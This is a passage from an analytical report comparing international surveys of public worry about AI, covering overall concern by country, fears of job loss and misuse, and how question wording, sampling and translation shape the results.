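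The relative figures also depend on which risks the pollster lists. Suppose the pollster had also asked about AI's use of electricity, and A had rated it 3.1 and B 3.3. The means would become 4.1 in A and 3.4 in B. Loss of control would then be 0.1 above the mean in A and 0.1 below it in B, so A would be relatively more worried about it, even though nobody had changed their rating.

Ratings near the top of a scale can also hide differences between risks. If job loss averages 4.6 out of 5, many people have given it the maximum, and they can't rate scams higher even if scams worry them much more. In countries where people often choose the top ratings, the gaps between risks tend to be small, and chance can easily reverse them.

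### Translation and tests of comparability

Gallup normally translates one set of core questions into each country's major languages, according to its *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026), but a faithful translation may still carry a different meaning. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Talking Risk* (2019) describes 90 cognitive interviews in eight countries for its World Risk Poll. In some languages the word for "risk" had more than one meaning. Most people took it as a threat to their safety, but a sizeable share thought of money, and of a bet that might ruin or enrich them. The Foundation added a definition that mentions danger, harm and loss but also says that risk can bring a reward. Without it, some people might have taken "the risks of AI" as a question about investment.

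Language can also affect how people use the scale. Harzing, writing in the *International Journal of Cross Cultural Management* in 2006, found that people gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English and more extreme answers to questionnaires in their native languages. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, where many educated people could answer in English, an English web survey might therefore show milder worry than home interviews in Hindi, Swahili or Hausa. Part of that difference could come from the language rather than from who was sampled.

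Researchers can test whether a set of questions measures the same attitude in different countries. Talik et al. (2025) call this measurement equivalence, or measurement invariance. The usual test treats each answer as

answer = starting level + weight × underlying attitude + error.

The starting level is the answer expected from someone whose attitude score is zero, and the weight is how much the answer changes as the attitude changes. If the weights are the same in two countries, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other variables, such as age. To compare the countries' average attitudes, they also need the starting levels to match. If Kenyans give a higher answer to one question than Canadians with the same attitude, that question has a different starting level in Kenya.

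The test needs several questions about one attitude. Pollsters usually ask only one question about each AI risk, so they cannot run the test on most of the answers that would go into a ranking. Researchers who have tested longer AI questionnaires have often done so in richer countries. Talik and colleagues, for example, studied Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tests its questions on military AI, but China is the only developing country among the nine places it covers.

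*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, repeated its analysis with only the measures that had enough answers in every country, and the results barely changed (a correlation of 0.994). Using only the 16 samples whose fieldwork began in 2024 gave a correlation of 0.935. The findings are therefore fairly stable, but a mistranslated question would give the same wrong answer in each check, and the study states that these checks do not establish that its questions work the same way in every language.

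### Worry for oneself and worry for society

One British participant in Gallup's interviews was not very worried personally, but did worry about jobs in general, especially for people early in their careers. Large surveys show the same split. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov asked about 2,000 people in each of six countries whether generative AI would make their own lives better or worse, and whether it would make society better or worse. Argentina was the only developing country included. More people were optimistic than pessimistic about their own lives in four countries, but clearly more were pessimistic than optimistic about society in three, including the United States. The balance of opinion therefore reversed between the two questions in at least one country.

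Asking people about their own jobs can also rank countries differently from asking about jobs in the country. In a hypothetical country C, where most people farm or trade in markets, 20 percent might fear for their own jobs and 60 percent for jobs in the country, because they expect AI to shut their children out of office work. In country D, where most people already work in offices, the figures might be 35 and 45 percent. D would then rank as more worried on the question about people's own jobs, and C on the question about jobs in the country. The 2026 Pew survey that Lippert reports on asked about jobs in the country, while Gallup International asked people about their own.

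The order of risks within a country can change for the same reason. A pensioner with no job to lose can still get scam calls, so they may rank scams first as a personal worry and job loss first as a worry about the country. Loss of control can hardly be treated as a separate personal worry, since a severe case would threaten everyone at once. A questionnaire with items on "your job", "your money" and "humanity" therefore mixes personal and social worries in one ranking.

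## How worried people are about AI overall

Most pollsters ask how people feel about AI in general before asking about particular risks. On most of these questions, people in developing countries are less worried than people in the West, though several countries are exceptions and the size of the gap varies considerably by question.

### The general questions

The Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life. They can say that they are mainly concerned, mainly excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent were equally both. Net concern, the concerned share minus the excited share, was therefore 43 points. Pew offers people in other countries the same three answers.

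Gallup uses yes/no questions to compare people's positive and negative feelings about AI, but it asks only those who have heard of AI. In the median country, 81 percent had, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), so the results there leave out about one adult in five.

Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous, and separately whether they agree that these products and services make them excited. In 2026, the shares agreeing with each statement were almost equal across 32 countries, and many people felt both emotions, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

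The survey Ipsos runs for Google has a question with two options, and its results are much more positive than those of Pew's 2025 survey. AI Expo Africa's *Google's study shows how public perceptions on AI have evolved* reports that 53 percent of people were more excited about AI's possibilities and 46 percent were more concerned about its risks. In Pew's survey, the median share of people who were mainly excited was 16 percent.

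The lack of a middle answer in Google's survey probably explains only part of that difference. In Pew's survey, a median of 42 percent chose the middle answer. Almost nine in ten of them would have to lean towards excitement when forced to choose for the excited share to rise from 16 to 53 percent. This estimate is rough, because medians for different answers can come from different countries. The sample may also have raised Google's figure, since its respondents were all online, and 86 percent of frequent AI users were excited. The wording may matter too, since a person can like the "possibilities" of AI and still dislike its spread through daily life.

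Public First found that just over a third of people across all 15 countries combined named AI a top concern. This figure is an ambiguous measure of fear, since people may name an issue simply because they expect it to change a lot.

### Where worry is high and where it is low

The table puts the main country results side by side. "Concerned" and "excited" mean mainly concerned and mainly excited, as shares of all adults.

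| Place | Pew 2025 | Pew 2026 | Gallup 2026 | Public First 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19% concerned | – | – | Among the most positive |
| Nigeria | – | 25% excited, fewer concerned | – | Among the most positive |
| Brazil | About half concerned | 52% concerned | – | Among the most positive |
| South Korea | 16% concerned | 21% excited, fewer concerned | – | – |
| United States | 50% concerned | 52% concerned | Negative feelings ahead | – |
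| Canada | – | 50% concerned | Near the top in worry | – |
| Australia | About half concerned | 53% concerned | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 47% of women and 32% of men concerned | – | Near the top in worry | – |

Roughly half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, the highest shares in Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025). The shares were lower in Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, and far lower in India, at 19 percent. The India figure also appears in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

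A year later the top of the list looked much the same. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of Pew's 37-country survey, puts Australia first, followed by the United States and Brazil, then Canada. It names five countries where more people were excited than concerned: Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. If that list is complete, then India, Kenya and Indonesia, where people are less worried than in the West on this measure, still had at least as many people mainly concerned as mainly excited in 2026.

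In 2025, no more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited about AI, according to the Pew Research Center. Where concern is low, most people either have mixed feelings or give no answer. Bangladesh is the extreme case, with only 10 percent of adults mainly excited in 2026 and even fewer mainly concerned. The remaining 80 percent or more felt both equally or did not answer. Bangladesh's net concern is therefore slightly below zero, like Nigeria's, but this does not show that Bangladeshis are optimistic about AI.

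Gallup's results are consistent with Pew's. Diego-Rosell notes that worry is high in Western countries, even though optimism outweighs concern across all 37 countries. He told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were near the top for worry, and that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", though he had not yet seen results for Germany or France. Positive feelings apparently still led in all six countries, since negative feelings were ahead in only three places. Many people in the six countries are evidently both worried and happy about AI.

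People were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than on their countries. Chalfant reports that majorities of those aware of AI in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to have a positive effect on their country.

Ipsos finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI on average, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI lists China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the most optimistic countries. The more worried countries are better described as Western than as rich. Lippert and colleagues at Pew describe concern as especially widespread in high-income countries, and their averages support this. But in rich countries outside the West, a group that includes Singapore, South Korea and Israel, concern is often closer to Nigeria's level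 than to Canada's.

Concern also varies widely within countries, which national figures don't show. Poushter and colleagues found that 59 percent of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the gap between the United States and India. Young Greeks were about as likely to be mainly concerned as Indians overall, so an online panel in Athens that drew mostly on people in their twenties could easily produce a figure for Greece close to India's.

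A similar problem affects some of the most striking figures from Africa. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports that 92 percent of Nigerians and Ghanaians say AI matters daily. The figure comes from a survey of 61,316 people in 32 countries in August and September 2025 by the FII Institute, a foundation based in Saudi Arabia. Yet when Pew interviewed Nigerians at home earlier that year, 32 percent had heard nothing about AI, so the FII sample probably consisted largely of better-informed Nigerians. Both surveys found Nigerians relatively positive about AI, but the 92 percent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

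### Brazil, Egypt and the Palestinian territories

Brazil is the largest exception, and survey results there conflict. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, Brazilians were as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned about AI in 2026. But GZERO Media lists Brazil, Nigeria, Vietnam and India as the countries in Public First's survey most positive about what AI will do for society, and Ipsos finds Latin Americans more excited about AI than Europeans.

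Sampling could explain some of this, because online panels leave out poorer and older Brazilians, but it cannot easily explain all of it. Suppose that 15 percent of Brazilian adults are offline and that all of them are mainly concerned. If 52 of every 100 adults are concerned, then 37 of the 85 who are online are concerned. That is 44 percent, still more than twice the Indian figure. However, panel members may be less concerned than other Brazilians who use the internet.

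The questions also differ, so both results can be right. A Brazilian may tell Pew that they feel uneasy about how fast AI is entering daily life and still say, when asked about society, that they expect AI to help on the whole. Using only one of the results to describe "what Brazilians think of AI" is therefore misleading. Pew's result is the better guide to the adult population, since its interviewers could reach people without internet access.

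Egypt, the Palestinian territories and the United States were the only places among the first 37 in Gallup's survey where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people already under a lot of stress may react more negatively to AI, though he added that Gallup's data could not separate feelings about AI from wider circumstances. Gallup's question counts several negative feelings, so the result could reflect anger or sadness rather than worry.

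Little other evidence confirms or contradicts the Egyptian result. The Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries outside the United States between February and May. The survey included the West Bank and East Jerusalem but not Egypt.

### The pattern since 2019

The first global figures came from the World Risk Poll of 2019, which Gallup carried out in 142 countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation. It asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In Latin America 49 percent expected mostly harm, compared with 47 percent in North America and 11 percent in East Asia.

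In 2021, Google researchers published a smaller study of eight countries. People in India, Nigeria and Brazil tended to describe AI as exciting, while worry was more common in the United States, Canada, Australia and France.

Much of this has held. North Americans are still among the most worried, and most Asian publics are still among the least. Nigerians were relatively positive in Google's study and remain so in Pew's. Earlier surveys also disagreed about Brazil, with the World Risk Poll finding Latin Americans pessimistic and Google's study finding Brazilians excited. Pew's Brazilian result is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one year's sample.

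The biggest doubt is about the poorest countries. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation's next World Risk Poll, in 2021, distrust of AI was greatest in lower-income countries, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. This seems to contradict Pew's results, but the World Risk Poll covered low-income countries and neither of Pew's surveys did. Worry could be high in the poorest countries, lower in countries such as India and Nigeria, and high again in the West. The questions also differed, and people may distrust a technology without being very concerned about it. Until there are recent figures for many low-income countries, the finding that people in developing countries worry less has been shown only for middle-income ones. Gallup's World Poll may provide those figures, since Gallup plans to cover about 140 countries.

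ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed how worried people were more than it changed which countries were most worried. Ipsos reports that attitudes shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and have changed little since. In that later period, people have become somewhat more positive about AI but also more nervous. Stanford HAI reports that the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 to 59 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52 percent.

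Pew's American figures have also moved slowly. The share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI rose from 50 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026, a change small enough to be due to chance. Net concern rose from 40 to 43 points.

Elsewhere, according to АПН, concern has recently grown mostly among young people, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia, although older people are still more concerned. If that continues, online panels will show more concern than they have so far, because young people are so heavily represented in them. Some shifts in national opinion could then look larger online than they are in the population.

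### India: 19 percent, 45 percent and a 14-point rise

Three survey results from India seem hard to reconcile. In Pew's 2025 survey, 19 percent of adults were mainly concerned about AI. In the Ipsos AI Monitor, the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. In a survey by the market-research company Forrester, 45 percent of people in India's metropolitan areas saw AI as a serious threat. A writer could cite the first result as evidence that Indians are relaxed about AI and the other two as evidence that they are alarmed.

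Pew's figure for India is a share of all adults, including the 26 percent who gave no answer. Among Indians who did answer, 26 percent were mainly concerned. The no-answer group was large partly because so many people knew little about AI. Only 14 percent had heard a lot about it, according to Tangermann.

The middle answer matters even more. If 19 percent were mainly concerned and 26 percent gave no answer, the other 55 percent were either mainly excited or equally concerned and excited. Pew found no country where more than about 30 percent were mainly excited. So at least 25 percent of Indian adults must have been in the middle group:

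100 − 19 − 26 − 30 = 25 percent.

Adding them to the 19 percent gives at least 44 percent of Indian adults who felt as much concern as excitement, or more. All of these people could reasonably call AI a serious threat if asked. Question wording alone could therefore explain the whole gap between Forrester's 45 percent and Pew's 19 percent, even if metropolitan Indians feel the same as other Indians.

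Sampling could produce it too. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that metropolitan adults make up a fifth of India's adults, and that 45 percent of them would have told Pew they were mainly concerned. For the national figure to come out at 19 percent, the figure in the rest of the country would have to be

(19 − 0.2 × 45) / 0.8 = 12.5 percent.

That is low but not absurd for places where many people have never heard of AI and would skip the question.

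The second explanation is doubtful, though. In many countries Pew found less concern among people who are online almost constantly than among people who go online less, and metropolitan Indians are surely online more than villagers. They might well be less concerned than villagers who have an opinion. But more of them have an opinion, which raises the percentage of them giving each answer. Only a survey that asked everyone the same question and broke down the results by place of residence would show which effect is stronger, so wording is the safer explanation.

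The Ipsos figures show a rise over time, while Pew's 19 percent is a share at one point in time, so the two do not directly conflict. Both pollsters conducted their surveys in the spring of 2025. An Indian who was only excited in 2024 but both excited and nervous by 2025 would add to the Ipsos rise, but in Pew's survey the same person would fall in the middle group and would not count towards the 19 percent.

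A rise of 14 points is also too large to attribute to chance in samples of a thousand or more. It may still overstate the change in India as a whole, because Ipsos samples urban Indians, who probably encountered chatbots and deepfakes earlier than others did. The rise does not mean that excitement fell.

Pew's survey is the best of the three for describing Indian adults as a whole, provided that the large no-answer group and the middle group appear alongside the 19 percent. The Ipsos series is more useful for tracking urban opinion over time. Forrester's figure gives some indication of how metropolitan Indians judge AI's dangers, and is better compared with answers to a similar question in London or São Paulo than with Pew's figure.

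### From general worry to particular risks

A public's overall view of AI can be a poor guide to its view of a particular risk. In Pew's 2026 survey, more South Koreans were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned, yet 76 percent expected it to destroy more jobs than it creates. That share tied with Australia's as the highest in the survey, even though Australians were the most concerned public overall.

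Gault reports that Gallup also found some people who felt positive about AI but did not trust it to give accurate information. A headline about optimism leaves out their worry about false answers. Trust in accuracy is only one kind of trust, and Diego-Rosell pointed out that people may also care whether AI is safe, fair or protective of their privacy.

A high level of general worry doesn't show how people rank the risks either. In 2026, the same share of adults in Brazil and the United States were mainly concerned about AI, but they may have had different risks in mind, such as scams in one country and job losses in the other.

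Public First asked people what worried them about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors among the most common concerns, and reports that many people described some form of AI "taking control". These results combine 15 countries, eight of them advanced economies and seven emerging ones. They show that many people think of loss of control, but not whether people in Nigeria mention it as often as people in Germany.

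General worry does matter for another choice, whether to focus on limiting AI's harms or spreading its benefits. Where most people are hopeful or undecided, a government faces less public pressure to restrict AI and has more freedom to spend on access to it. This gives some support to LaForge's point about missed use, at least for Nigeria and Ghana, but less for Brazil, where about half of adults are mainly concerned. Even in Nigeria the support would be weak, because people can be excited about AI without fearing that they will miss out on it, and none of these general questions measures that fear.

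## Worry about job loss

Pollsters have asked about job loss in more countries than they have about any other specific AI risk, but the two largest surveys found opposite patterns. Pew found in 2026 that people in rich countries are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Gallup International, which finished its interviews in January 2026, a few weeks before Pew began, found more worry in poorer countries. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* treats employment as a Western concern, which fits Pew's result. Gallup International's result fits LaForge's view that job displacement is already a problem in the Global South.

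### The two results

Pew asked people whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country as a whole over the next 20 years. In the median country, 46 percent expected fewer jobs, 9 percent expected more and 25 percent were unsure, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries* (2026). Those expecting fewer jobs outnumbered those expecting more in 34 of the 37 countries. АПН reports that Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job gains than losses, by 27 to 26 percent, effectively a tie.

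Gallup International asked people in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their own job. According to The Express Tribune, 36 percent were worried, 46 percent were not, and 14 percent were outside the workforce. The net score (worried minus unworried, before rounding) was −9.

| | Pew 2026: jobs in the country | Gallup International 2025–26: own job |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most pessimistic | Australia and South Korea (76% expect fewer jobs), United States (71%), Greece (68%), Canada and Britain (61%), France (60%) | Philippines (+61), India (+40), Indonesia (+36), Peru (+33), Ecuador (+25) |
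| Among the least pessimistic | Nigeria (26%), India (29%) | Estonia (−45), Sweden (−44), Norway (−43), Denmark (−42), Kazakhstan (−40) |
| By income | More pessimism in richer countries | Low-income +7, middle-income 0, high-income −20 |

India is near the bottom of one list and near the top of the other.

Gallup International's averages by income group hide large differences between countries. The Philippines and Kazakhstan, both middle-income at the time of the survey, scored 101 points apart, while the averages for low-income and high-income economies differ by only 27. Worry was highest in South-East Asia (+27) and South Asia (+22), and lowest in West Asia (−26), slightly below Western Europe (−22). Even within South-East Asia, Malaysia scored only +9, according to The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026). The survey shows strong fear for one's own job in parts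 of Asia and Latin America, but not in developing countries generally.

The International Social Survey Programme's 2024 round supports the Philippine result. About six in ten people across 29 countries worried about AI and jobs, and the share was highest in the Philippines.

### Unsure answers

In Pew's survey, 29 percent of Indian adults expected fewer jobs, 21 percent expected more, 12 percent expected little difference and 35 percent were unsure. Among those with a view, 47 percent (29 out of 62) expected fewer jobs, so the 29 percent figure makes Indians look less worried than they are.

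Unsure answers still cannot explain the whole gap with the United States. If every Indian who was unsure or gave no answer came to expect fewer jobs, the share would be

29 + 35 + 3 = 67 percent.

That is below the American figure of 71 percent, which does not include any unsure Americans. Nigeria's figure could be at most 73 percent, because 27 percent of Nigerian respondents expect more jobs. It would exceed the American figure only if almost everyone who was unsure or expected little difference expected fewer jobs instead. Even at 73 percent, it would be below the figures for Australia and South Korea.

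People found Gallup International's question easier to answer. Its published shares imply that only about 4 percent of respondents worldwide gave no answer, although the figure was higher in Pakistan. Most workers can say whether they worry about their own job more easily than they can forecast the national labour market in 2046.

### People outside paid work

Homemakers, students and pensioners have no job for AI to take. In Gallup International's survey they count towards the total but not towards either side of the net score, so they pull the score towards zero. They cannot turn a country's positive score negative, or the reverse. In Pakistan, 13 percent were worried and 10 percent were not, which gives a score of +3. Among the 23 percent who gave one of those answers, the score is

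(13 − 10) / 23 = +13 points.

India's +40 and Sweden's −44 would both move further from zero if the pollster excluded people without paid work. The averages for income groups are less reliable because the share of adults in paid work varies by country, but this variation is very unlikely to explain the contrast between South-East Asia and Western Europe.

### Time horizon

Pew asked about the next 20 years, while press accounts of Gallup International's question don't mention a time frame. Perhaps people in rich countries expect heavy job losses eventually but feel safe for now, while people in poorer countries expect the losses sooner.

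Surveys with other time horizons make this unlikely. In late 2024, Ipsos asked people in 34 countries how likely AI was to create jobs in 2025. In China, 77 percent of people thought this likely, as did 74 percent in Indonesia and 58 percent in India, compared with only 36 percent in the United States and 29 percent in Germany (reproduced in MUFG, *AI's Impact on Labor Markets*, 2026). Even over a single year, people in several developing countries were more hopeful about jobs than Western publics, as in Pew's survey.

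People can expect AI to create some jobs and eliminate others. Ipsos iSay's *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?* (2026) reports that 67 percent of people in the next Ipsos survey, a year later, expected AI to cause widespread job losses in their country during 2026. In the earlier survey, an average of 43 percent expected AI to create jobs. If both figures had applied to the same year, at least 10 percent of people would have expected both. The 67 percent is also well above Pew's median of 46 percent, even though Pew asked about job losses over 20 years. Question wording, answer options and samples evidently affect the share of people who expect losses more than the number of years does.

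In an older survey of 21 countries, charted in Voronoi's *Will AI Replace Jobs?*, 54 percent of respondents thought a computer or machine would probably or definitely replace them in their jobs within ten years. The shares were highest in India, Pakistan and Indonesia. The figures probably come from the 2023 Global Public Opinion on AI survey, which covered the same countries. Fear for one's own job was therefore already high in these three countries a year after ChatGPT's release, and surveys that don't specify a ten-year period also find it there.

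### Interview method

Pew relied heavily on face-to-face interviews in developing countries, while most of Gallup International's members used web forms. If this difference caused the contrast, the contrast should disappear when a pollster uses the same method in rich and poor countries.

The difference between doorstep and web interviews does not explain how these countries rank. Ipsos normally surveys both Indonesians and Americans online, and Indonesians were far more hopeful on its question about job creation, which matches Pew's order. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), which surveyed adults who use the internet, again found Indians more worried than Americans about their own jobs, this time without a difference in interview method. Two-thirds of respondents in India and South Korea agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared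 with about half in the United States and China.

Survey method may still affect the size of the gaps. Gallup International found a net score of +1 among people with less education and −14 among those with more. If that pattern also holds within countries, online panels in poorer countries understate fear for one's own job because they include too many graduates, and correcting for this would widen the gap with the West. But the education figures pool all 61 countries, so they may partly reflect lower levels of schooling in poorer countries.

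### Own job and jobs in the country

The most plausible explanation is that people in some places report more worry about their own jobs than about jobs in their country as a whole, while people in other places report less.

| | Expect fewer jobs in the country (Pew, all adults) | Agree AI might replace their own job (S&P Global, internet users) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29% | Two-thirds |
| South Korea | 76% | Two-thirds |
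| United States | 71% | About half |

Americans are more pessimistic about the country's jobs than about their own, and the gap is larger when the question about their own jobs is stricter. In February 2026, roughly 18 percent of American workers told Gallup that technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15 percent in 2025, according to LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement*. The shorter period explains some of the gap between this 18 percent and the 71 percent for the country's jobs, but many Americans evidently expect AI to take other people's jobs.

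In India the relationship is reversed. Pew interviewed adults with and without internet access, but this difference between the samples cannot easily explain a gap of nearly 40 points. If 60 percent of Indian adults were online and, as an extreme case, they included all of the 29 percent who expected fewer jobs, then 48 percent of online adults would have expected fewer jobs, still well short of two-thirds. The gap would close only if fewer than about 44 percent of Indian adults were online, or if people who answer online surveys were unusually anxious about their work.

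People can reasonably fear for their own jobs while feeling hopeful about employment in their country. GZERO Media links optimism in developing countries to the hope that AI will drive economic growth. An accounts clerk in Chennai, for example, may believe that AI will create more jobs in India than it destroys, but that the new ones will go to younger people with engineering degrees.

The two pollsters also asked different questions, since Pew asked for a forecast and Gallup International asked about worry. People worry more about an unlikely loss when it would ruin them. A Danish worker who thinks AI may well replace them can count on unemployment benefits, while a street photographer in Jakarta probably can't. The Express Tribune reports that financially insecure people were more likely to see AI as a threat to their jobs, which fits this account. But India, Pakistan and Indonesia still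 came first in the 21-country survey, which asked what people expected rather than what they feared. Insecurity may raise worry in these countries, but people there also think replacement is more likely.

Some respondents may have had machines other than AI in mind. The question asked in 21 countries mentioned "a computer or machine", which a farm labourer could reasonably take to include a combine harvester. That might help explain why fear was so high in countries where much of the work is manual.

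None of these surveys asked the same people both questions in rich and poor countries over the same period, so the explanation remains an inference. But unsure answers cannot reverse Pew's order for India and the United States, and people outside paid work cannot reverse the sign of a country's net score. Neither order depends on comparing face-to-face interviews with web forms. Citing only one of the two surveys to show that developing countries worry more, or less, about AI and jobs leaves out half the evidence.

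### Age and awareness

Younger people are often more pessimistic, both about jobs in their country and about their own. In India, 33 percent of adults under 35 expected fewer jobs in the country, compared with 30 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 20 percent of those aged 50 and over. The News International reports similar age differences in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Canada, France and Sweden. Gallup International found that younger people were somewhat more worried about their own jobs, but a difference is almost inevitable there because the older group includes pensioners.

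Expectations of job loss can change quickly. In the United States, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among those aged 65 and over, it rose from 58 to 63 percent. Young Americans had been less pessimistic than the middle-aged and are now level with them. Younger workers in Europe are also among those who fear for their jobs, according to a European Commission survey that *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) compares with Pew's.

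Age differences within countries do not explain the differences between them. Developing countries have younger populations, which by this pattern should make them more pessimistic on Pew's question, not less. The effect would also be small. If 10 of every 100 Indian adults were under 35 instead of over 50, the national figure would rise by about 1.3 points, while the gap with the United States is 42 points.

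Part of the age gap in India may come from older people being unsure. Many older Indians know little about AI, and Business Standard notes that people with less awareness were generally more likely to be unsure. The 20 percent figure for those aged 50 and over may therefore reflect a lack of opinion more than confidence about jobs. Awareness rises with national income. In 2026, 13 percent of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with a median of 31 percent. In around half of the countries, people who had heard more were more likely to expect job losses.

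This may be a smaller version of the contrast between the two surveys. People who follow AI news tend to predict that the country will lose jobs, but educated people, who probably follow it more, worry less about losing their own.

### Inequality

Pew also asked whether AI would increase or decrease the gap between rich and poor. In every country, more people expected it to increase the gap than to decrease it. The shares expecting an increase were highest in South Korea (54 percent), Australia (52 percent), the United States (46 percent), Greece (42 percent) and Canada (41 percent), according to АПН. Across the countries, a median of 28 percent expected an increase and a median of 36 percent were unsure.

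In India, 23 percent expected a wider gap, 21 percent little difference and 12 percent a narrower gap, while 39 percent were unsure. Here the unsure answers matter more than they did for jobs. If all of them became pessimists, the Indian share would be 62 percent, above South Korea's. To match the American 46 percent, about six in ten of the unsure would have to expect a wider gap:

(46 − 23) / 39 = 59 percent.

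Among Indians who have a view, only 41 percent expect AI to increase inequality. Western publics are therefore probably more pessimistic than Indians about inequality, as they are about jobs in their country, but the evidence on inequality is weaker.

Pakistan had the highest share of people who expected AI to reduce inequality, at 24 percent. In most countries, no more than 10 percent did. This is some evidence that optimism about AI in parts of South Asia extends to who will benefit from it, although even in Pakistan more people expected AI to increase inequality than to reduce it.

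Advocates for developing countries often mean another kind of inequality, the gap between rich and poor countries, which is closer to LaForge's idea of missed use. The Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of Americans expect AI to widen that gap.

### Worry and the effects on work so far

Business surveys give a rough idea of how AI has affected jobs so far. Worldwide, the share of companies reporting job gains from AI over the past 12 months was 5 percentage points lower than the share reporting losses, according to S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026). S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026* (2026) reports a balance of −6 points in the United Kingdom. The balance was also negative in mainland China, but neutral in India and positive in Brazil.

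These results match neither survey of the public well. Indians are among the people most worried about their own jobs, but Indian companies report no net effect yet. In China, where 77 percent of people thought in late 2024 that AI was likely to create jobs, more companies have since reported cutting staff because of AI than adding staff. Workers may still be right about future losses. The net figure also counts companies rather than jobs, so a firm that dismisses a thousand people counts the same as one that hires two.

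The risk to work that developing countries export is harder to judge from such figures. British companies reported cuts in administration, customer service and finance, the kinds of work that call centres and back offices in India and the Philippines do for foreign clients. If those clients replace that work with AI, Filipino workers have good reason to worry, whatever local employers do with the technology. This may partly explain the Philippines' score of +61, but exposure to foreign clients is unlikely to be the only cause, because Indonesians are also very worried and Indonesia has a much smaller outsourcing industry.

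National balances can also miss these losses. A British bank that ends its contract with a call centre in Manila may report no job losses of its own, and the call centre may blame its job cuts on the lost client instead of AI. India's neutral result could combine losses in customer support with gains in software. To test whether the fear is justified, researchers would need employment figures for the exporting industries and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of weaker demand.

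## Worry about scams, deepfakes and misinformation

Pollsters often ask about job loss on its own, which doesn't show whether people worry more about everyday misuse. In two large surveys, the same people answered questions about several AI risks. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), led by the University of Melbourne, covers 13 risks in 47 countries. Ipsos's survey for Google, conducted in autumn 2025, covers eight risks in 21 countries.

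Neither survey clearly shows everyday misuse as the top worry in developing countries. In Google's survey, respondents in India, Nigeria and South Africa ranked scams, deepfakes and false information sixth of eight, lower than in most Western samples. Respondents in Mexico and Argentina ranked them second, as Americans did.

### Three worries that pollsters often merge

Worry about everyday misuse of AI includes at least three different fears: losing money to a scammer who uses a cloned voice, appearing in a fake sexual image, and believing a forged video of a politician. Someone could be very worried about one and hardly at all about the others, but most pollsters combine them.

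| Survey | Losing money to fraud | Being impersonated or sexually depicted | Being misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG–Melbourne | No separate item; hacking and "harmful use" come closest | Deepfakes fall under misinformation | One item, plus separate questions on elections and online content |
| Google–Ipsos | Merged with the other two | Merged with the other two | Merged with the other two |
| Microsoft | Scams | Deepfakes; sexual or online abuse | AI "hallucinations", or false answers, in the Indian results |

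Neither KPMG nor Google listed false health information separately, so their surveys cannot show whether people worry more about it than about other misinformation, such as faked speeches.

The sponsors have different interests in these items. KPMG benefits when people are worried and want safeguards, while Google and Microsoft sell or promote tools against online fraud and abuse.

### The order of 13 risks in the KPMG study

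KPMG's respondents rated each risk separately. For each one, the table shows the share who were at least moderately concerned and the share who said they had personally experienced or observed it.

| Risk | Concerned (%) | Experienced or observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, such as hacking or malware | 85 | 44 |
| Loss of human interaction | 83 | 55 |
| Misinformation or disinformation, including deepfakes | 82 | 52 |
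| Loss of skills and dependency | 82 | 48 |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82 | 41 |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81 | 40 |
| Job loss | 80 | 42 |
| System failure | 79 | 46 |
| Human rights being undermined | 79 | 34 |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77 | 54 |
| Disadvantage from unequal access to AI | 76 | 40 |
| Environmental impact | 69 | 34 |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68 | 31 |

The first seven risks are within five points of each other, and gaps of two or three points within a single country could easily be due to chance.

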